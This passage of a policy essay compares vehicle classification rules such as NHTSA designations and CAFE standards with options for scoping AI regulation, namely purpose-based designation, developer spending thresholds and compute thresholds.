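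A law can also classify products by their purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* compares a large Ford F-150 pickup with a small Fiat and argues that the danger depends on how people use them, not only on size and power. In 1977 NHTSA tried to classify vehicles by their main purpose, but it ended up measuring seats and bumpers. Its recent attempt to identify working vehicles also relied on a number, which S&P Global reports was a score of more than 5,500 pounds in the proposal. General-purpose AI models are even harder to classify by purpose because their makers sell them for almost everything. Yew and colleagues expect some companies to describe an education product as a general-purpose model to escape the rules for high-risk uses, and others to define a system's intended use narrowly so that responsibility passes to their customers. A regulator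 that designates models case by case can look past such descriptions, but it needs expert staff, and companies get less warning.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate developers instead of models, for instance every company whose annual spending on AI research exceeds a set amount. A company could not escape the rules by training one model with less compute. The rules could also cover risks that do not belong to any single model, such as the theft of research secrets or sabotage by employees. Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds, because the particular dangers come from the models themselves and because the companies that make them vary considerably. A spending threshold would miss a small team that cheaply distilled a dangerous model from someone else's.

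Fuel economy law suggests another difficulty with regulating companies instead of individual models. CAFE standards have always applied to companies, yet carmakers still had a reason to build trucks because the standard each company had to meet depended on how the law classified its vehicles. A law for AI developers would create the same incentive if it required more of them for "frontier" models than for others. Applying the same duties to all of a company's models could avoid this, but the company would then have to pay to assess many models that pose little risk.
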